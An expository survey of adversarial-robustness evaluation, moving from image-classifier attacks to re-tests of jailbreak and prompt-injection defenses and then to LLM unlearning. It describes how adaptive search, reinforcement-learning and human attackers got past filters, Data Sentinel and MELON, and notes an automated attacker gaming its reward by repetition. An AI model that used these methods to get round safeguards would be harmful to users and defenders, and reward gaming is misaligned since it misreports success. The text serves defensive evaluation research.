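Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, responded to the same failures by trying to remove the tester's choices. They had seen researchers follow the published guidelines and still overestimate robustness, and they blamed the lack of a procedure that works without tuning for each new defense. They traced many failures of projected gradient descent to the choice of step size and measure of error.

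The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, depends on the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the labels. If $z_i$ is its score for label $i$, then the probability is $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the gradient for an image with true label $y$ is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla z_i.$$

Suppose a classifier's scores are 12 for the true label and 8 and 2 for two others. The true label then has a probability of about 98%, and the gradient is small but usable. If the designer multiplies all scores by 100, the classifier makes the same decisions, but the other probabilities fall below $10^{-173}$ and the computer rounds them to zero, so every term in the gradient becomes zero. On one published CIFAR-10 defense, Croce and Hein found that the gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and that dividing the scores by a constant made the ordinary attack much more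 effective.

Their alternative measure, the difference of logits ratio, divides the true label's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

In the example this is $-4/10 = -0.4$, and it stays $-0.4$ after the multiplication by 100. It becomes positive once the classifier makes a mistake.

Croce and Hein wrote Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent, so that testers would have to choose only the number of steps and not their size. It starts with very large steps. At set intervals it checks whether at least three-quarters of the recent steps increased the error and whether the best result has improved. If progress has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far. Across 43 defended models, an ordinary attack with a good fixed step size left an average accuracy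 of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the new measure. Auto-PGD left 54.00% and 48.53%. In this comparison, changing the measure of error lowered accuracy more than changing the step size did.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the earlier ones, so it counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with a version of the new measure that aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
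- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses 5,000 queries per image and no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it reduced accuracy below what the designers had reported, and for 13 models the difference exceeded ten percentage points. They recommend it as the minimum test for a new defense and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. Tramèr and colleagues had broken four of the same defenses by hand, and on two of them their attacks succeeded completely while AutoAttack succeeded only partly. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defenses that reject suspicious images, such as the detector of Roth and colleagues.

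*RobustBench* is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its maintainers run the test themselves and admit only models that AutoAttack can evaluate reasonably well, so they exclude classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, classifiers with random steps, and classifiers that run an optimization before giving an answer. These exclusions roughly match the three sources of obfuscated gradients in the ICLR 2018 defenses. The maintainers acknowledge that the rules could bias the leaderboard and say they will relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

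Because designers could adapt their defenses to AutoAttack, the maintainers also invite outsiders to attack the listed models, and they publish the lowest accuracy measured so far. A warning flag marks evaluations that may be unreliable. In 2021, the top CIFAR-10 entry kept 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the best known attack. Adversarial training had kept 47% in 2018 under the same limit on changes to the images, but the 2021 model used additional training data, which helps considerably.

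### A defense that passed the checklist

AutoAttack measures a defense's accuracy under attack but does not show whether the attack suited the defense. Many researchers used the five warning signs from the 2018 re-test to judge that. Popovic and colleagues tested this practice on parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights and learns how much to add. Its designers had reported finding none of the five signs.

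On 100 classes of ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 color steps, an adversarially trained network kept 50.94% accuracy under a ten-step attack without the noise and 60.60% with it. When Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradient over 25 random draws at each step, the accuracy with the noise fell to 44.50%, so the noise had made the network weaker. In all 16 combinations of network, limit and type of noise that they tried, the noise appeared to raise accuracy under the ordinary ten-step attack but lowered it under the averaged one.

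The checklist probably missed this because the noise only blurs the gradient, which still points roughly the right way. Longer attacks therefore still beat shorter ones, and larger changes still help the attacker. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a defense without the warning signs is sound, although Popovic and colleagues relied on the designers' report that this defense had passed the checklist. They recommend adding an averaged attack to the checklist but warn that the expanded checklist may still miss some cases.

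### Indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) describes how to detect faults while an attack is running. It lists six ways a gradient-based attack can fail, with an automatic check and a remedy for each.

| Failure | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it produces an error | Replace the faulty operation on the backward pass |
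| Noisy gradient | Tiny random changes to the image alter the error by 10% or more on average | Average over random draws |
| Lost success | The final image fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best image found |
| Stopping too early | The error is still improving by at least 1% of its range over the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Ignoring part of the defense | The image fools a simplified model but not the real one | Attack the whole defense |
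| Getting stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change | Use a different measure of error |

The third failure is a programming error, which Pintor and colleagues found in the projected gradient descent attacks of four widely used software libraries. These attacks returned the last image they tried, even when an earlier image had fooled the classifier and the last one had not.

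The researchers applied the checks to seven defenses whose accuracy had been between 32% and 95% in their original tests. Every original test triggered at least one indicator, and after the remedies accuracy was at most 9%. Two evaluations that the researchers considered sound, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network, triggered no indicators. These results come from 100 images per defense, and the researchers knew beforehand which evaluations were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often the indicators would raise a false alarm.

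The experiments also show why an ensemble such as AutoAttack needs more than one loss function. Against defensive distillation, Auto-PGD left 99% accuracy when it used cross-entropy and 0% when it used the difference of logits ratio. Against part of a detector-based defense, cross-entropy was more effective, leaving 3% accuracy compared with 68%.

The indicators also correctly suggested that a better attack existed against k-Winners-Take-All. This defense keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, which makes the classifier's output change abruptly. The improved attack left 9% accuracy, but two indicators still appeared for some images. Tramèr and colleagues had already found a stronger attack, which averaged over 20,000 random changes per step instead of 2,000. It left 0% accuracy on the ordinary version of the defense and 0.16% on an adversarially trained version, for which its designers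 had claimed 50%.

Pintor and colleagues also ran both versions of Auto-PGD on six respected defenses, five of them from *RobustBench*. For every defense, the attack with no limit on changes failed on at least two of the ten images they checked. They call all of these evaluations unreliable. That seems too strong a judgment on the leaderboard, because they ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, on 100 images per model. They do caution that a stronger attack may still succeed when no indicator appears, just as software that passes its tests may still contain bugs.

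### Planting an adversarial example

In 2022, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a test that an attack must pass before its failure counts as evidence that a defense works. They compare a defense paper to a proof. A critic can reject a proof by finding one flawed step, but has usually had to break a defense to challenge it. Their test lets a critic show that the evidence is faulty without breaking the defense. The tester changes the defended model so that it certainly has an adversarial example, then checks whether the original attack can find one. For a typical classifier, the test has six steps.

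1. The tester takes one test image and makes two sets of randomly altered copies. Copies in the first set stay well inside the permitted limit, and this set also includes the image itself. Copies in the second set lie exactly at the limit.
2. He runs both sets through the defended network up to its last layer and records the network's internal values.
3. He trains a new last layer to tell the two sets apart from these values. If it cannot do so perfectly, he leaves the image out of the test. He also scales the new layer's scores to the range of the old ones, because very large or small scores can make an attack fail by themselves.
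4. The old network with its new last layer is a classifier with two labels. It gives the original image one label and the copies at the limit the other, so each of those copies is a permitted change that causes a mistake.
5. He runs the attack from the defense's original evaluation on this classifier and records whether it finds any permitted change that flips the label.
6. He lets a random search make about as many tries as the attack made.

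The share of images on which the attack succeeds is its test score, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. The test leaves most of the network unchanged, so anything there that disrupts the gradient will also disrupt the attack. The random search measures how hard the test is, because a high score means little if random guessing succeeds nearly as often as the attack. The tester can make the test harder by adding more copies from well inside the limit, or by moving the boundary between the labels closer to the planted examples. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds. If no version allows this, the attack fails the test.

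Defenses with detectors need two tests. In the first, the planted examples must get past the detector. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this test if the detector rarely rejects anything in the modified problem, so in the second test the attack must instead find an image that the detector flags.

The researchers applied the test to thirteen published defenses, six of which Tramèr and colleagues had also broken. The original attacks on eleven of the defenses failed the test. Others had already broken nine of these eleven, and the remaining two had no known break when the test flagged them. One of the two, a 2021 defense by Sarkar and colleagues, had an attack that scored 0.04, meaning it found a guaranteed adversarial example only 4% of the time. The defense's code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After the researchers fixed this and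 raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack got a perfect test score and reduced accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other was a detector whose designers had attacked only the classifier. An attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to under 12%.

Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the designers had set it to move images away from the label the classifier predicted instead of the true label. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test could not reveal this because its two-label classifier always labels the original image correctly. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

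Some attacks fail the test but still break the defense, as four of the improved attacks did, including the one on mixup inference, which its creators had said could be stronger. Such a break is still real, but if an attack fails the test and doesn't break the defense, that is no evidence that the defense works. Zimmermann and colleagues treat passing as necessary but not sufficient, and they expect designers with unusual defenses to build their own versions of the test. Since the tester does not need to know how robust the real defense is, the test could also be part of a reward for AI agents.

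### Evaluation practice in 2025

Better tests have not made evaluations consistent. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, December 2025) describes three continuing problems with how researchers test attacks. Studies use different models and measures of success, so their results are hard to compare. Software libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code. Some attacks also get extra restarts or tuning, which makes them look better than attacks that had less computation.

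The AttackBench benchmark gives every attack the same number of forward and backward passes and records the best image found along the way. For each model, it plots the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each size of change to the image. An attack scores 100% if it matches this curve everywhere, and less the further it falls short. The score depends on the other attacks in the comparison, so if all of them miss the same adversarial examples, the best of them will still score well.

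The benchmark covers 102 attacks and nine networks. Auto-PGD was among the best attacks, but it scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with one library's code and 26% with another's. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details such as the number of restarts and the measure of error. Two papers can therefore both report testing with Auto-PGD even though one used a much weaker version of it.

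## Twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, re-tested in 2025

By 2025, the designer of an image defense could run AutoAttack and compare the result with a public leaderboard. Designers of defenses for language models had no such standard, and many tested only against collections of old attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and other organizations re-tested twelve of these defenses with new attacks. The designers of most of these defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The paper has since appeared at USENIX Security 2026.

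The researchers chose defenses that work in different ways and tested each one much as its designers had. Because the tests differ, the figures show whether each defense withstood attack but can't be used to rank the twelve.

### How the defenses work

Three of the defenses add instructions to the model's input and leave the model unchanged. Two of them target prompt injection. Spotlighting uses special delimiters to help the model tell the user's instructions from outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model does not lose track of it. The third, RPO, targets jailbreaks with a protective instruction, found by automated search, that worked against a collection of known and newly generated attacks.

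Three other defenses train the model on examples of attacks and rely on it to generalize to new ones. Circuit Breakers does this for jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign do it for prompt injections.

PromptGuard, PIGuard, Google's Model Armor and Protect AI's detector are filters, separate classifiers that read the model's input or output. The system replaces anything they flag with a standard refusal. Model Armor's design is not public, but the other three are small language models fine-tuned on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks.

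The last two defenses depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text, and the system rejects the text. MELON runs an AI agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a dummy request to summarize the same material. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, it is probably following instructions in the material instead of the user's request.

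### Four attacks built on one loop

Nasr and colleagues describe existing attacks as versions of one loop rather than inventing a new kind of attack. In each round, the attacker proposes some text, scores the target's response, selects the most promising attempts and updates the method.

| Attack | Who or what proposes the text | How it is scored | What changes between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | A program that swaps tokens | The target model's error | The text |
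| Reinforcement learning | A language model | A formula written for the particular defense | The attacking model's weights |
| Search | A language model that rewrites earlier attempts | A second language model rates the response from 1 to 10 | The pool of earlier attempts |
| Human | Contest participants | The participants watch the agent, and software checks for success | The participants' ideas |

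The reinforcement-learning attacker had 32 sessions of five rounds each for every case. It also received the methods section of the paper describing the defense, so it could adapt its attacks to that defense. The search attack could make up to 800 queries per case. The researchers used the gradient-based attack only on RPO because they consider such attacks on text unreliable.

Images are much easier to attack automatically than text, because an attacker can change a pixel's color very slightly. Text consists of discrete tokens, so a gradient-based attack has to calculate an ideal change and then round it to a real token, which may have quite a different effect. A small change in wording can also affect a model's behavior in large and unpredictable ways.

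Scoring is also difficult because an agent either forwards the private files or it doesn't, and an attacker who learns only that can't tell which failed attempts came close. Nasr and colleagues say that the search would then be essentially random, so they had a second model rate each response.

### Why they think practice had become worse

In most of computer security, people find the best attacks, with software to help them. Research on image classifiers was unusual because simple programs broke defenses far more effectively than any person could. According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers then treated language models like image classifiers and built similar programs to attack them, but the programs were slow, expensive and hard to tune, and experts working by hand routinely beat them.

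With no good automated attack available, designers tested their defenses with static attacks or with a generic attack on a small budget. Nasr and colleagues call this strictly worse than the state of adversarial example research a decade earlier. That is a little too strong if they mean how often designers adapted their attacks, since almost no designers of image defenses published in 2017 had tried an adaptive attack either. But a generic attack on images would at least break an undefended network, which a generic attack on text often fails to do.

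### What the adaptive attacks achieved

The re-test ran seven of the defenses, and MetaSecAlign as a model in its own right, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks with tools such as email and chat while an attacker plants instructions in what the tools return. The re-test used 80 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal. The table gives the share of these pairs in which the attack succeeded, first for AgentDojo's own fixed attack and then for the search attack. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

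| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
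| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that 2% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against it. In the re-test, the fixed attack succeeded 5% of the time and the search attack 96%.

On benchmarks other than AgentDojo, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, and the gradient-based attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attack also succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It got past Data Sentinel in every trial, and the target model did the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model would.

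According to the paper's text, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% comes from a test that ran Spotlighting on top of MetaSecAlign, which had already been trained to resist injections. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to 28%, so in this case the fixed attack was enough to reveal that the defense did almost nothing.

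The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense. A designer who used it to test any of these defenses on that model would have measured perfect robustness and could have credited the defense. But the search attack broke the undefended model 75% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses make a model no more robust than it already was, but on GPT-5 Mini the search attack succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 75% without it. They believe a larger budget would break this model too. They may well be right, since they ran the search only once per case and its results varied a lot between runs, but they did not test this.

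PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 74% without it. A filter that blocks so much harmless text will also block some attacks, and the researchers doubt that PIGuard would remain as resistant if it were tuned to a tolerable rate of false alarms.

### Why the defenses failed

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request to the model, which doesn't help when the planted text presents the attacker's goal as a step toward fulfilling that request. Filters have a related problem because many successful injections looked like routine office notes, and a classifier that isn't given the user's request has little basis for flagging them.

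Training language models on known attacks failed, as it had for image networks that did not face a fresh, strong attack at every training step. The three defenses that train on attacks made their training examples with a mixture of rules and optimization, and in most cases the new attacker beat them by imitating the developer's instructions.

Data Sentinel and MELON relied on secrets that were easy to replace, which Kerckhoffs's principle permits, but the attackers never needed to learn them. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attacker redefined the task while leaving the key intact. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, even though the attacker was not told the defense existed. When the attacker knew MELON's design, it soon found text that made the agent act only in the real run, and it succeeded 95% of the time.

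The Data Sentinel test also shows how easily a tester could stop too soon and report that an adaptive attack failed. The attacker's early attempts all failed and its score stayed low. Partway through training, it found a few attempts that partly worked, and it then improved quickly.

### People against automated search

For the human attack, Nasr and colleagues ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of the 40 challenges had a model, a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. Participants were not told the model's real name or whether a defense was running. The organizers paid extra for the shortest successful text, so people kept working on challenges that others had already beaten. Participants beat every challenge, and their entries included 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

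The researchers could compare people and search on 29 combinations of scenario, model and defense. Search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries, while at least one participant succeeded on each of them.

The human figure counts a combination as broken if any one of up to about 500 people working independently succeeded, while the search attack had a single run with no fresh starts. Only three participants tried all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than search, and the other two did worse than search. The contest therefore shows that a large crowd finds attacks that one automated run misses, but not that a typical skilled person is a stronger attacker than search. The researchers list most of these caveats themselves.

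Per-attempt success rates from such a contest are even harder to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard running and 9.3% without it. A filter that only blocks text can hardly help the attacker, so the difference probably reflects who submitted what, and how often.

### Judges that mistake harmless answers for harmful ones

The automated attackers sometimes found ways to score well without succeeding. When the reinforcement-learning attacker attacked StruQ and could choose both the phrase the model had to produce and the text around it, it learned to repeat a string many times. This scored well because language models tend to continue repetitions, but it showed nothing about the defense. Nasr and colleagues warn that a classifier that judges whether answers are harmful is also a model that an attacker can fool.

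*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by Leo Schwinn and co-authors, measured this problem, which Schwinn's 2025 paper had already raised. They ran five common ways of eliciting harmful answers, including plain requests with no disguise, on four language models with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. An automated judge flagged answers as harmful, and people then labeled 6,642 of the flagged answers on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper's text gives 78% for this number and 22% for the remainder, evidently by mistake.) Their bar for harm was low, since an answer counted if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked.

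The researchers then tested four other widely used judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. A majority vote would not have solved the problem, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes, and on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

The sample is difficult because it contains only answers that one judge had already flagged as jailbreaks, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would recognize. The study shows that a flagged answer is weak evidence of a jailbreak, but not that judges do no better than chance across all of a model's answers.

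Best-of-N is the attack that benefits most from a poor judge. It sends many slightly altered copies of a request, up to 10,000 in this study, and succeeds if the judge flags any answer. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 attempts is $1 - 0.999^{10000}$, or about 99.995%, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. On one small model, best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They suggest making this correction routinely, collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first, and using requests whose answers are easier to judge. On the 41 easiest requests, the judges' average accuracy rose to only 70%.

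Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that small datasets and inconsistent methods add noise to evaluations, as unreliable judges do, and that this noise sometimes makes it impossible to compare attacks and defenses fairly.

Judge errors matter less for most of the twelve re-tests, because software can check whether those attacks succeeded. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested with requests for harmful content. For the others, an attack succeeded if it made an agent take a specified action, or made a model produce a specified phrase or do a specified task.

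### Does an unlimited attacker say anything about deployment?

A company that runs a filter may reasonably care more about the attacks it receives than about those a laboratory with a GPU cluster could mount. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, writing that filters are easy to install and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, which makes them useful as one part of a larger defense.

However, their own figures suggest that breaking most of these defenses didn't take much compute. Where the search attack on AgentDojo succeeded, it needed a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defense. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which almost anyone could afford.

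The attacker's access is a better reason for doubt. The search attack used the target's responses and, when it faced a filter, the filter's confidence score. A criminal who plants instructions in a stranger's inbox sees neither, and he doesn't know what the stranger will ask the assistant to do. He could practice on his own copy of the same product, but he would still have to guess the stranger's situation. The re-test shows that an attacker with good feedback can break these defenses, but it doesn't measure how often that will happen in practice.

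Repeated attempts make up for some of the attacker's ignorance. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. An automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The gap between 99% and 63% suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others, which a single average hides.

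### Re-tests in 2026 and defenses that held

Other researchers have found the same pattern, though not always to the same degree. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarizes an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, who bypassed each of the eight injection defenses they tested more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best fixed attack with the best adaptive attack on each of several defenses. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones, a much smaller jump than from near zero to 90%. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li, an attacking model reads the target's earlier replies and changes its approach. The success rate is between 0% and 1% if only the attacker's first turn counts, so every target would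 look nearly safe in a test that stopped there.

Some designers now limit their claims to what they tested. *RAISED* (October 2026) proposes a training method and claims robustness only against fixed injections. The paper also tests the method against a published adaptive attack, but in most cases the attack's reward stayed at zero throughout, so the attack had nothing to learn from. The paper does not report this as a success for the defense, because a failed optimization run is not evidence of robustness. It is still unknown whether the method resists adaptive attackers.

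The defenses that have held up best do not rely on the model to recognize an attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine configurations meant to keep secrets. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but code that checked each response before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is probably practical only where the defender can say in advance exactly what must not get out.

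For agents, the corresponding defense is a fixed program outside the model that decides which actions are allowed, whatever the model has been persuaded to do. CaMeL, for example, plans the agent's actions from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of the re-test because injections were bound to fail in most of its scenarios. They add that such defenses suit only some tasks. An assistant that has to act on the contents of an email can't plan everything beforehand. Narisetty and colleagues also point out that controlling actions doesn't stop planted text from making a summary misleading.

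They object that researchers have tested these systems mostly on fixed attacks, the same method that had made the twelve defenses look good. They therefore attacked Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a set of permissions, and averaged the results over three groups of AgentDojo tasks. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. Their adaptive attack targeted Progent's only language model, which writes the permissions, and succeeded 2.6% of the time.

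This is weak evidence that Progent is robust. An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is probably a poor attack, much as a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one is. Narisetty and colleagues think their disguise made the injected instruction less persuasive to the agent. If we take the more successful attack for each group of tasks, the average success rate is 4.8%. The team also used a small model that ignored every injection in one of the three groups even without a defense, wrote only one attack template, and works for a company that builds products on the same principle as Progent. They acknowledge most of these limits. Under attack, Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

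### The public contests of 2025 and 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from several companies. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and didn't reveal this in its reply to the user. Some attempts succeeded against every model, including Meta's SecAlign-70B, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

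Claude Opus 4.5's low rate of 0.5% is the share of about 12,000 attempts that worked, from novices' first tries to experts' last ones. Participants still broke the model in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, or 35%. That figure is closer to what the earlier sections call the worst case, because it counts a scenario as broken if anyone broke it. For every model, successes kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants did not run out of attacks.

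Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single exchange, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, while real attackers usually know less. For an attacker with the same knowledge, the rates are only a lower bound.

The researchers also tried a sample of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, though there were only 44 such attacks. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A list of attacks collected from weak models is therefore a poor test of a strong one, which is a further problem with fixed benchmarks.

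The organizers planned to repeat the contest because fixed benchmarks go out of date quickly, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks carried over from the contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, also returned to the 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Their attacker, a group of cooperating AI agents, broke 6 of the 80 within 25 queries against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's additional protections running. A year earlier, the search attack had broken all 80 on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually within about 25 queries.

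They then built a new test of 100 scenarios, turned off the protections outside the model, and varied the model that ran the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, resisted in at least 96% of the scenarios when any weaker model ran the attacker, and several of those attackers never succeeded. When Gemini 4 Argon itself ran the attacker, it resisted in 87% of the scenarios if the attacker was limited to 150 queries and in 66% if it could use the full 320. The attacker's goals in this test were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as logging a health measurement, and the model might have refused a dangerous one. A tester who used only the weaker attackers would have concluded that the model was almost completely robust.

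## Unlearning methods and the recovery of unlearned knowledge

Jailbreaks work because a model still has the knowledge that its developer trained it to withhold. Unlearning is meant to solve this by changing the model's weights until the knowledge is gone. Developers may also want to use it because European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, and publishers object to models that can recite their books. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes methods meant to remove the knowledge from those meant only to suppress it, so that the model behaves as if it had forgotten. Suppression may be enough for a chatbot that only its developer runs, but not for a model whose weights are published, because anyone can then try to recover the knowledge by fine-tuning the model, that is, training it further on text of their choice.

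The ideal result of unlearning is the model the developer would have got by retraining from scratch without the unwanted text. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, call retraining impractical for dangerous knowledge because the training datasets are very large. Most methods therefore fine-tune the trained model.

### Gradient ascent, preference losses and RMU

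Unlearning methods usually need two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains ordinary text on which the model should behave as before.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set $D_f$. Write $\pi_\theta(x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to a text $x$. Training normally raises this probability, while gradient ascent lowers it by minimizing

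$$L_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

This quantity has no lower limit, so the method never finishes. If the model gives the correct next word probability $p$, the method pushes down its score for that word in proportion to $1-p$, so it pushes hardest when the model has already forgotten the word. The damage soon spreads to the model's other abilities. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) ran gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors that a model first learns and then has to forget. After unlearning 5% of the material, the model scored 0.008 for general usefulness, compared with 0.599 for a model trained without that material.

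The usual remedy is to add a second term that rewards good performance on the retain set. Combining gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set is called gradient difference.

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) borrows from methods that train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and treats the forget set as rejected answers. Let $r$ be the current probability of a text divided by its probability under the original model. The loss can be written as

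$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big],$$

and its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the start $r=1$ and the multiplier is 1, so the two methods begin identically. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used for TOFU, the multiplier falls to 0.18 once a passage has become ten billion times less likely, which is not extreme for a long passage. NPO therefore slows down as the model forgets. In the same test, it left a usefulness score of 0.454.

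Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal state instead of its output. As a language model reads, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. On the forget set, RMU pushes this list $h(t)$ for each token $t$ toward a fixed random direction $u$, scaled by a constant $c$:

$$L_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\Big[\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\Big].$$

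RMU's second loss term keeps the model's activations close to their original values on the retain set. The later layers then receive noise when the topic is dangerous. Ren and colleagues classify RMU as suppression, and gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, though they add that many removal methods may only suppress knowledge.

### The first scores

Researchers first scored these methods by asking the model questions after unlearning. A common test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model that has forgotten the tested material should score about 25%. Testers also ask general-knowledge questions to check that the model has kept its other knowledge.

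By this measure, the methods do well. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent, NPO and RMU to a version of Llama 3.1 that scored 57.6% on the security questions. Each method lowered the score to between 23.9% and 28.7%, close to chance.

A low score shows only that the model does not answer when asked directly. Examining the model's internal states does not establish that the knowledge is gone either. Deeb and Roger point out that linear probes, simple classifiers that read those states, find little hazardous knowledge in models treated with RMU, although people have jailbroken those models. RMU had resisted many automated attacks before people broke it by hand.

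### Bringing the knowledge back

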